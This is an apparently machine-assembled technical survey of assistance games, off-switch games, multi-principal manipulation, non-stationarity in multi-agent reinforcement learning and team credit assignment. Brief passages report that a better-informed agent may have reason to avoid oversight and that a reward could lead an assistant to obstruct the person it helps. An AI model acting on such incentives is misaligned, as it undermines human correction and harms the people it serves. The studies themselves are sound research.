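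An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers a reward from behaviour, but it assumes that the person acts as she would if she were working alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that she can do better by choosing actions that inform the agent. Suppose a principal values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so working alone she would make two staples. An agent that assumed she was acting this way would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the agent will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the agent's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

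"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proved that finding the best pair of policies for the principal and agent reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state. The agent's current probabilities for θ, the unknown parameters of the principal's reward, then summarise everything it needs from the past. Such planning problems are still hard to solve, so early assistance games were very small.

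### When to ask and when to defer

An agent that is uncertain about its goal can calculate the value of asking a question. Suppose it assigns probability 0.6 to the principal wanting A and 0.4 to the principal wanting B. The right act gives a reward of 10, the wrong one gives −10, and asking reduces the reward by 1.

Act at once, on A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Ask, then act on the answer: 10 − 1 = 9

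The agent should ask as long as asking reduces the payoff by less than 8. If the agent assigns probability p to A, acting at once has an expected payoff of 20p − 10, so a question that reduces the payoff by 1 is worthwhile until p reaches 0.95.

Acting first can be better than asking when mistakes are easy to undo. If the principal can reverse a wrong act and still get the right one, losing 1 in total, acting first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, which is more than asking is worth.

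The same arithmetic applies to being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an agent can act, shut itself down, or propose an action and let the human stop it. With the numbers above, proposing A to a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, while acting without asking is worth 2. If the human errs with probability e, proposing is worth 10p − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is less than 1 − p. An agent that is 60% sure therefore defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 95% sure defers only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent can also be too uncertain, deferring so much that it is of little use.

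According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent that knows things the human doesn't may have reason to avoid oversight, and giving the human more information sometimes makes the agent defer less.

### From toy problems to Minecraft

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Later test problems still had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used one with more than 10^400, a version of the building game Minecraft in which a person sees the plan of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both can place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Together they gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for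 each incorrect one.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed at this. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Basing its reward only on the blocks it placed itself, along with other adjustments, raised its share of the house to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

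AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, uses these predictions to compare sequences of moves. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

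The researchers then used 18 recorded games by five people to improve the simulated builder. They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that imitate how companies train commercial ones. The first learned to predict a builder's moves, much as code-completion tools predict a programmer's next line. The second was the same model fine-tuned on recordings of an expert human assistant.

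| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants without knowing which was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed that it removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

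The comparison probably overstates AssistanceZero's advantage somewhat. The expert recordings used for fine-tuning covered only nine games. The comparison also left out a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. The model lists possible readings of a request, simulates the user's answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. On a household planning test, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. The method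 often skipped the question when users could easily correct a wrong answer, as in the calculation above. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as they spent more effort on reasoning. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results may not fully apply to people. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) instead trains the assistant to make this trade-off, giving it the penalty for asking as an input.

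Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games, where the principal's preference can change from round to round. In the long run, the principal and assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. The guarantee assumes that the principal also follows a prescribed algorithm, that the assistant sees the reward after each round, and that the principal's preferences don't change in response to what the assistant does.

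### Goals the agent has not considered

AssistanceZero was tested on houses it had not seen, but they came from the same collection as its training houses. In real use, the true goal may be one the agent never considered. Suppose the principal in the earlier example wants C, to which the agent gives probability zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise that probability. If the agent asks the principal to choose between A and B, the principal names the less bad one. The agent then becomes certain of a wrong goal and stops asking.

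*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the list of possible goals change during the conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and later rule out dairy. A language model proposes new goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs. In shopping, household and coding tests, this method matched users' intentions better than methods that kept no explicit list. Updating the list makes it less likely that the right goal is missing, but Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is guaranteed to find it.

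*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that being unsure which utility function a person has still assumes the person has one. A changing list of goals answers this only in part, since the agent still maximises something at each moment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids inferring a goal and instead trains a coding assistant to increase the effect of the person's own next actions, for example by completing the predictable parts of a program. So far the evidence comes only from competitive programming problems.

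### Wrong models of the person

An agent's assumptions about how behaviour relates to goals determine what it learns from behaviour. In the earlier example, an agent that trusts every answer expects 9 from asking. If the answers are right only 60% of the time, it gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average, less than the 2 it would have had without asking. Assuming that the human makes no mistakes can also prevent learning. In simulated navigation tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent did best when it expected the human to make some mistakes. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour, and when it expected perfect behaviour, too many goals predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

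Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a case in which the wrong model of a person makes the agent impossible to correct. A person and a robot each have one block left to add to a structure. The person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot thinks she may want one at the side and one on top. She puts hers at the side. If the robot assumes she acts as though alone, it calculates that she was certain to make this move under her real goal. Under the other goal, the probability was one half, because either block could come first. If the robot gave her real goal a probability of b beforehand, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.25 that is only 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top. Whenever b starts below one third, she cannot stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

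Lazarski and Fernández Fisac design the robot to interpret a person's moves as deliberate signals of her goal. If she had wanted a block on top, she could have put one there, so when she puts a block at the side, the robot infers that she wants both at the side. They prove that this resolves the uncertainty in one step when every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. Critics worry about people who aren't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is still more responsive to what people do. This is true in their example, but it leaves open how often the robot would mistake an accidental move for a signal.

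Better data helps with this problem. Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight models of the builder, and the two that assumed near-optimal play predicted real people worst and produced the worst assistants. The most useful models combined imitation of recorded players with some planning.

### Several principals, one agent

A single agent may also serve several people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the game is then no longer fully cooperative, because the agent maximises some combination of everyone's rewards, while each person cares about their own and may gain by misleading the agent.

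Suppose a heating system sets the temperature to the average of what two people choose while it is learning. One wants 18 degrees and the other wants 22, so honest choices give 20. If the second person chooses 26, the average is 22. The first can then choose 14 to bring it back to 20, but the system will have learned the wrong preferred temperature for each of them.

If three people each have one favourite temperature and like other temperatures less the further they are from it, the system could use the middle choice instead of the average, and nobody would gain by exaggerating. No such fix exists in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people can have any preferences, a deterministic rule that never rewards strategic behaviour must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. Adding chance to the rule helps little. Manipulation is also easy to compute for a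 common form of inverse reinforcement learning. In a later version of the paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give a fast algorithm that finds the misleading demonstration that benefits the demonstrator most. They compare this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was taught by them to make racist remarks in less than a day.

They propose that the system learn from choices that have real consequences for the people making them. Someone who has to sit in a room at 26 degrees while the system learns has a reason to be honest. They calculate that in a vote among three people over three options, a voter has a reason to lie under one third of possible preferences if the vote only helps decide the result. The share falls to one ninth if voters also experience the option they vote for and care about that as much as about the result.

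Even when people choose honestly, an agent that follows their choices can pick the option with less total value, because a choice shows which option a person likes best but not by how much. If two people value X at 0.51 and Y at 0.49, and a third values only Y, at 1, then X wins two to one, although its total value is only 1.02 and Y's is 1.98. Fickinger and colleagues reduce this loss by having the agent refuse to repeat an option that a person has already chosen, which makes people reveal their second and third choices.

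Similar problems arise when developers train a language model on many people's judgements. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies training rules under which raters can gain little or nothing by misreporting their preferences. An organisation can also decide in advance whose wishes take priority. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) takes the ranking of users as given and tests whether a shared assistant follows such rules, including limits on whose private information it may reveal to whom.

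## Keeping learning stable while every agent changes

A principal can state its objective perfectly and still get poor results because its agents are all learning at once. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed for an environment whose rules stay the same, but each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose behavior changes as they learn. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

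### Why other learners break the assumption

If all the other agents keep to fixed policies, an agent can average over their actions. Its chance of reaching a given state after its own action is the average of that chance over the others' possible actions, weighted by how often they take each one, and its expected reward is averaged the same way. In Garrido-Merchán's exact result, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the best policy in that process is a best response to the others. If the others have memory, like a player who defects forever after one betrayal, the state must include what they remember.

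As the other agents learn, the weights in those sums change, so the agent's transition probabilities and rewards change too, even though the environment is the same. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's expected return can then change while its own policy stays fixed. The usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies, because the values it estimates keep changing.

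Huh and Mohapatra stress that this drift comes from other agents' learning, which has a structure and often responds to the agent itself. More data therefore won't average the drift away as it would random noise. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. If one agent favours paper, its opponent has reason to learn scissors, which gives the first agent reason to learn rock, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

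In a stag hunt, a modest drift in the partner's policy is enough to change which action is best. Two agents get 4 each if both hunt stag, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and 2 if its partner also hunts hare (1 in the version above). If the partner hunts stag with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p for hunting stag and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p for hunting hare.

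| Chance that the partner hunts stag | Value of stag | Value of hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 2/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The best action changes at two thirds. If both agents switch to hunting hares, their total falls from 8 to 4, even though their reward functions haven't changed.

### What old experience does to an estimate

Many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Suppose the partner's chance of hunting stag drops from 0.9 to 0.5, and half of the buffer dates from before the drop. The partner then hunts stag in about 70% of the stored steps, so the agent estimates that stag is worth 2.8 and hare 2.7. It keeps hunting stag and earns 2.0 a round, when it could earn 2.5 by hunting hare. It will switch only when about 58% of the buffer is new.

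Q-learning without a buffer also lags, especially when α, the step size in its update rule, is small. In a one-round game, the average estimate for stag takes 12 stag hunts to fall from 3.6 to below 2.5 when α is 0.1, but only two when α is 0.5. However, a large α makes the agent overreact to bad luck. While the partner still hunts stag nine times in ten, a single failed hunt cuts the estimate from 3.6 to 1.8 if α is 0.5, well below the estimate of 2.9 for hare. If α is 0.1, the estimate falls only to 3.24, so the agent keeps hunting stag.

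The agents' own training methods add to the drift. Learners usually act at random less often as training proceeds, so their partners face a changing mixture of deliberate and random actions. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the replay buffer and the target network, a copy of the value estimates that the algorithm refreshes only periodically, as two further sources in deep Q-learners.

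### Ways of sorting the responses

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) sorts responses to changing agents by how an agent treats the others. An agent can ignore that the others change, forget old data, prepare for known types of opponent, learn a model of the others, or reason about how they reason. Papoudakis and colleagues instead group deep-learning methods by technique and add communication and centralised critics, which estimate value using every agent's information during training.

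In a later survey, *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) compare methods by how closely they tie the agents together in training, since closer ties improve coordination but are harder to scale to large groups. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), another survey, classifies non-stationarity by what changes, how it changes over time, and what evidence of the change the agent receives. These distinctions matter to a principal because an announced change in rewards calls for a different remedy than a gradual, unannounced change in a partner's behavior.

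### Ignoring the change

An independent learner runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Independent Q-learning, for example, gives each agent its own Q-values. This works if the other agents change slowly enough for the learner's estimates to stay accurate. The computation also grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

The typical failure is that agents settle on a safe but poor outcome. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents receive the same reward, which depends on both their actions:

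| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent plays A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

While the partner explores at random, A is worth −3.33 on average, B −4.67 and C 1.33, so both agents learn to play C and collect 4 instead of 10. The same can happen in the stag hunt, where hare is the better choice against a random partner.

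Garrido-Merchán also calculates the long-run behaviour of agents that revise their choices one at a time and sometimes make mistakes. His stag hunt has slightly different payoffs, but the gain from switching actions is the same, so the results apply here. With frequent mistakes, both agents hunt hare 43% of the time. As mistakes become rare, this rises above 99.99%. More data or a larger network won't help, because the agents are correctly learning which choice is safer with an unreliable partner. The usual remedies bias the estimates toward good outcomes, for example by starting them high, raising them faster than lowering them, or discarding some of the worst results.

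Yet independent learning has done better on some hard problems than this theory suggests. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent PPO on battles in which each agent controls one unit of a team. They compared it with another group's results for MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic. Independent PPO had the higher median win rate on three hard maps: 80% against 0%, 60% against 9%, and 90% against 80%.

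They attribute this to clipping, a feature of PPO that removes the incentive to change a policy very far in one round of training. With their limit of 0.2, an agent that takes an action half the time gains nothing in that round by raising that action's probability above 0.6. If every agent is trained this way, each agent's partners also change gradually. Without clipping, performance was poor on all six maps they tested. Lowering the learning rate instead did not produce the same benefit, so slower learning alone doesn't explain the advantage.

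Small changes by individual agents can still compound. If 27 agents each make their chosen action 20% more likely, that combination of actions becomes about 137 times as likely. If each change is limited to 3% (0.03), the combination becomes only about 2.2 times as likely. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) therefore recommends limits such as 0.03 to 0.08 for large teams, but notes that clipping does not always keep changes within the chosen limit.

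These results come from favourable conditions. All the agents received the team's reward and shared one neural network, so their interests did not conflict. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also suggest that StarCraft is forgiving because agents can coordinate over a series of moves instead of all at once. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that independent PPO still performed worse overall than QMIX, a leading team-training method.

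On other tasks, independent PPO can do much worse than MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) trained agents for 30,000 episodes to redistribute resources among centres in a network. Over the last 100 episodes, MAPPO's average reward was −5.68, compared with −17.81 for independent PPO, and the worst-served centre received 31% better service under MAPPO. However, *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a centralised critic does not necessarily improve cooperation. Independent PPO is therefore a sensible baseline, but its success in StarCraft is weak evidence that it will work for a principal whose agents have conflicting rewards.

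### Forgetting, and learning at different speeds

An agent can discard old data or give it less weight. This assumes that other agents' recent behaviour predicts what they will do next better than their older behaviour does. The method fails when the agent forgets something it will need again, or mistakes a run of bad luck for a change in the other agents.

An agent can instead reweight the old data in its replay buffer to correct for the change in its partner's policy. If the partner used to hunt stag 90% of the time and now does so 50% of the time, the agent multiplies the weight of old rounds in which the partner hunted stag by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the weight of those in which it hunted hare by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimates then become 2.0 for stag and 2.5 for hare, which are correct for the partner's new policy. Papoudakis and colleagues report that such a correction significantly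 improved independent Q-learning on one StarCraft task. However, the agent needs to know the partner's old and new policies. The corrected estimates can also be noisy, because in 20 stored rounds the partner will have hunted hare only about twice, and those two rounds now carry half of the total weight.

WoLF-PHC, an algorithm by Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso, varies how fast an agent learns. WoLF stands for "win or learn fast". An agent adjusts its policy slowly while it earns more than its average past policy would, and quickly when it earns less. An agent that is doing well therefore gives the others time to adapt. The method depends on judging correctly whether the agent is winning, which is difficult when the value estimates are out of date.

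In two-timescale learning, agents learn at different speeds. With α = 0.1, an estimate lags about ten rounds behind a steady change. If the partner's chance of hunting stag falls by 0.01 per round, the agent's estimate for stag is about 0.4 too high. If the chance falls by 0.001 per round, the estimate is only about 0.04 too high. A fast learner with a slow partner therefore faces a nearly fixed environment and can stay near its best response. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes such a rule, in which one player takes much smaller steps than the other, with a proof that it converges in two-player zero-sum games. That proof doesn't cover mixed-motive games, and separately owned agents have no obvious reason to agree on who should learn slowly.

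### Preparing for known types

A designer who knows what kinds of partner to expect can prepare an agent for them. In Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning, the designer labels each of the other agents as a friend or a foe. The agent assumes that a friend will choose whatever is best for the agent and that a foe will choose whatever is worst for it. In the stag hunt, it hunts stag with a friend, expecting 4, and hare with a foe, which guarantees at least 2. If the label is wrong, the agent gets 0 when a supposed friend hunts hare, and 3 when a supposed foe hunts stag, although it could have had 4 by hunting stag too.

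Meta-learning uses practice instead of labels to prepare agents for change. In a method that Papoudakis and colleagues describe, training looks for a starting policy that does well after a little further learning. In tests where agents played the same opponent repeatedly and could learn only between games, the method adapted better than those that simply kept learning. However, this preparation relies on future opponents changing in ways similar to those in training.

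### Modelling the others

An agent can also predict what the others will do and respond to that prediction. One method adds a second neural network that encodes the opponent's behaviour and passes the result to the network that chooses actions. In another, the agent infers a partner's goal by finding which goal would make its own policy produce the partner's actions. This method works best when the two agents choose actions in similar ways.

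According to Papoudakis and colleagues, many of these methods need the other agents' observations and actions. A firm can record these while training its own robots, but it often cannot get them for a competitor's. None of the methods in their survey had been tested with agents joining or leaving, which is normal in a market or on a road. Lin and colleagues add that an agent learns from a history that mixes several versions of its partner's policy, so a model can fit that history well and still describe a policy the partner no longer uses.

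One proposal makes each agent's current policy readable by writing it as a computer program. A language model reads the other agent's code and writes a best response, then revises it using game scores and tests that check whether the code runs. This worked in several small coordination games and in a grid world where agents collect food. However, every agent must reveal its code, and agents that respond to each other's latest program can still cycle endlessly in rock-paper-scissors.

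Agents can also tell one another what they see or plan to do. CommNet, for instance, gives every agent the average of the other agents' internal signals. Communication is harder when interests conflict. Garrido-Merchán cites a standard model in which one agent knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to overestimate it. However much bandwidth the agents have, at most three distinct messages can be informative in equilibrium if the ideal overestimate is 0.05, and none can if it is 0.25.

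### Reasoning about their reasoning

An agent can try to predict what other agents predict about it, since they may be modelling it too. The interactive partially observable Markov decision process, a model by Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi, includes the other agent's beliefs in the hidden part of the state. Those beliefs may be about the first agent's beliefs, and so on, so the calculation has to stop at a chosen depth. Each additional level requires more computation.

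Choosing the wrong depth of reasoning can be worse than not reasoning at all. If the simplest player in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a player who thinks one step ahead plays paper, and one who thinks two steps ahead plays scissors. The two-step player beats the one-step player but loses to the simplest. In the stag hunt, what the higher-level agents do depends on how they expect the lowest-level agent to act. If it acts at random, they all hunt hare, but if it hunts stag more than two thirds of the time, they all hunt stag.

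All of these methods try to cope with other agents' learning, but an agent can also exploit that learning by choosing actions to influence what the others learn.

### Detecting a change

An agent that can detect when conditions change does not have to discount its old data all the time. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested a detector called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR) in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. PPR averages the team's return over the last eight episodes, measures how quickly that average is changing, and checks whether the ten latest measurements differ from earlier ones.

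In their test, a speaker sees the colour of a target and sends a message to a listener, which has to move to the target. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the colours of the landmarks or the rule for which landmark earned the reward. The table shows average results from three runs for each type of change.

| Detector | Delay after reward change | Delay after colour change | Alarms before the change |
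| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPR | 251 episodes | 262 episodes | 8–11 |
| Smoothed returns only | 104 episodes | 52 episodes | 298–300 |
| Raw returns | 18,424 episodes, with two runs missed | 4,178 episodes, with two runs missed | 0–0.3 |

Testing the smoothed returns directly gave the shortest delays, but it also gave an alarm about once every 67 episodes before anything had changed. Random alarms at that rate would have "detected" the change about as quickly. PPR's delays are much shorter than the roughly 2,000 episodes between its false alarms, so it probably did respond to the change. But it gave about as many alarms after the change as before, and an agent that discarded its experience at each alarm would do so about 20 times per run, usually for no reason. The detector also monitors only returns, so its alarms don't show which of the environment, the reward rule or a partner's behaviour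 has changed.

### A principal that adjusts incentives

A principal that changes the agents' rewards during training adds another source of change to their environment. In the stag hunt, an agent that sees only its total reward can't tell a new bonus of 0.8 for hunting stag from a partner who now hunts stag 70% of the time instead of 50%, because either would raise its average reward for stag from 2.0 to 2.8.

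Withdrawing an incentive too early can also make learning unstable. Suppose both agents hunt stag half the time and the principal introduces that bonus. Stag is now worth 2.8 and hare 2.5, so the agents hunt stag more often. If the principal withdraws the bonus when they reach 60%, stag is worth 2.4 and hare 2.6, so they go back to hunting hare. If it then restores the bonus and again withdraws it too early, the agents can cycle between stag and hare. If it waits until they reach 80%, stag is worth 3.2 without the bonus and hare 2.8, so the agents can keep cooperating after the bonus ends.

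Old data causes problems here too. In the experiment by Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, the replay buffer could hold a million steps, as many as the entire training run, so even at the end about half of its contents came from before the change. A principal that changes a reward rule can recompute the stored rewards under the new rule, but the buffer still won't show how the other agents would respond to it. The principal can also announce the new incentive and include it in what the agents observe, so that they don't have to infer it from their rewards.

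If the principal is also learning, it faces the same problem in reverse, because the agents may later respond differently to the same bonus. Adjusting incentives much more slowly than the agents learn can help, as can training the agents and the principal in separate stages.

### Signs of trouble in training curves

A plot of returns may not show cycling. Garrido-Merchán ran a standard learning rule on rock-paper-scissors for 2,000 steps. The agents' distance from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.20, and one agent's probability of playing rock fell from 0.4 to 0.14. Yet the average return stayed near zero because the two policies were changing together. Plotting how often each agent takes each action would show the movement. Another check is to calculate how much each agent could gain by switching to a best response.

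A sudden collapse in returns may mean that an update changed a policy too much. That is the likely cause if stricter clipping prevents the collapse. But returns can also collapse while each agent responds sensibly to the others, as when the chance of a partner hunting stag falls below two thirds and both agents switch to hunting hares. The principal then needs to restore their confidence in each other or change the incentives. An early decline is not always a reason to stop training. In the *CoRe-MARL* experiment, the gap in service between centres widened at first because some improved before others, but MAPPO later narrowed it.

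A third warning sign is that results depend heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. After the reward change, PPR's delay averaged 251 episodes across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 196. In the stag hunt, small differences early in training can decide which equilibrium the agents reach. If half the runs end with 4 per agent and half with 2, the average is 3, which no run produced, so the principal should look at each run separately.

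## Giving all agents the principal's reward

A principal that trains every agent itself can remove the conflict of objectives by giving each agent the principal's own reward. The remaining problems concern learning. An agent can't tell from the shared reward what it contributed, and a team can settle on a poor plan or fail to coordinate on one of two good ones.

### What a shared reward hides

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. If one player is the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the weaker one shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. They call this the lazy agent problem. Unlike the worker in a principal-agent problem, the weaker player gains nothing by saving effort. It responds correctly to the rewards it sees,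 but it never gets the practice it needs to improve. With a shared reward, an agent can also receive credit for something a teammate did out of its sight, and then repeat whatever it was doing at the time.

Working out which agent caused a result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the team grows. Suppose a robot could add 4 to the team's reward by changing its action, while each other robot's contribution varies at random with a standard deviation of 2. With four other robots, about 8 trials of each action are enough for the gain to be twice its standard error. With 100 others, it takes about 200.

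Rewarding each agent for its own results avoids this noise but can lower the team's total reward. Suppose three warehouse robots can collect orders A, B and C, worth 10, 6 and 4 to the firm, and each order needs only one robot. Robots 1 and 2 both go to A and robot 3 goes to B, so the firm earns 16 and misses C. If the firm rewards each robot with the value of its order, split equally when two robots arrive, robots 1 and 2 get 5 each. Either would get only 4 by going to C, so both stay at A.

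A difference reward avoids this. It is the team's reward G minus what the team would have earned without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

Robot 1's difference reward is 16 − 16 = 0, because robot 2 would have collected A anyway. If robot 1 moves to C, it gets 20 − 16 = 4.

| Reward scheme | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 1 if it moves to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
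| Shared | 16 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Split by order | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any change in the agent's action changes its difference reward and the team's reward by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other agents. However, the principal has to know what would have happened without each agent. A firm can find this out by rerunning the episode in a simulator with one robot missing, but that isn't possible with a morning's traffic in a real city. Sunehag and colleagues call difference rewards potentially impractical for this reason.

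*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) proposes a compromise for teams whose total reward is the sum of individual ones. An agent counts a teammate's reward only from the moment its own action could have affected that teammate. For example, if a warehouse robot needs ten steps to influence another, it ignores the other's rewards until then. This removes noise without changing the goal, because the ignored rewards could not have depended on the robot's action. In the paper's theoretical bound, the number of samples needed falls tenfold for ten agents that never affect one another, but does not fall if every agent affects every other immediately. The designer has to know which agents can affect which others, or estimate this from data.

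### Training together, acting apart

Agents often have to act on their own observations alone, because communication is slow or unavailable. During training, though, the principal may have a simulator that reveals the full state and every agent's observations. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm uses all of this information, but each finished policy uses only its own agent's observations.

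The principal could instead train one large agent that controls the whole team, but ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions. Sunehag and colleagues found that such a central learner could end up with one active agent and one lazy one. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a value for the joint action doesn't show which action an agent should choose on its own. Researchers have mostly dealt with these problems in two ways. Value decomposition splits the team's value into a part for each agent, while centralised critics use the team's information only to evaluate separate policies.

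### Splitting the team's value

Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, assume that the team's value is approximately a sum:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Each Qᵢ depends only on agent i's own observations and action. The algorithm applies the Q-learning update to the sum, with the team's reward as r, and adjusts every agent's network. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest Qᵢ. Together these actions also maximise the sum, so the agents need no coordinator.

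QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the individual values. The team's value may depend on them in any way, provided that raising one agent's value never lowers the total:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX enforces this by allowing no negative weights in the mixing network. Other networks compute those weights from the full state, so the state can still raise or lower the total. As in VDN, the total is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest value, so finding the best joint action for ten agents with five actions each means comparing 50 values instead of 9.8 million. After training, the principal can discard the mixing network.

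Suppose two agents get a reward of 1 for opening a door, which opens only if both push. If they try all four combinations of actions equally often, the closest VDN can get to the true rewards by adding one value per agent is 0.75 when both push, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. VDN would therefore choose the right actions even though its values are wrong, while QMIX can represent the rewards exactly.

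Both methods fail on a slightly harder table, which Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) used in *QTRAN*. The two agents share the reward shown:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

After 20,000 steps of random play, VDN estimated the value of the best joint action, in which both agents choose A, at −5.42. QMIX estimated it at −8.08. Under both methods, each agent chose B or C, for a reward of 0. VDN fails for much the same reason as independent learners do. Against a partner that plays at random, A averages −5.33 and the other actions average −4. VDN adds up the agents' individual values, and a sum can't represent that A is good only when the other agent also chooses it.

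QMIX fails because no monotonic function fits the table. If an agent's own value is higher for A than for B, QMIX must rate A at least as high as B when the partner plays B, but the rewards are then −12 for A and 0 for B. If its own value is higher for B, QMIX must rate B at least as high as A when the partner plays A, but the rewards are then −12 for B and 8 for A. The value QMIX learned is close to −8, the average reward of the five outcomes in which someone plays A.

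The constraint is only part of the explanation, because training also didn't reach a monotonic table that fit better. A table with 8 for the best joint action and −6 everywhere else would have had a total squared error of 288 instead of 320, and agents using it would have chosen A.

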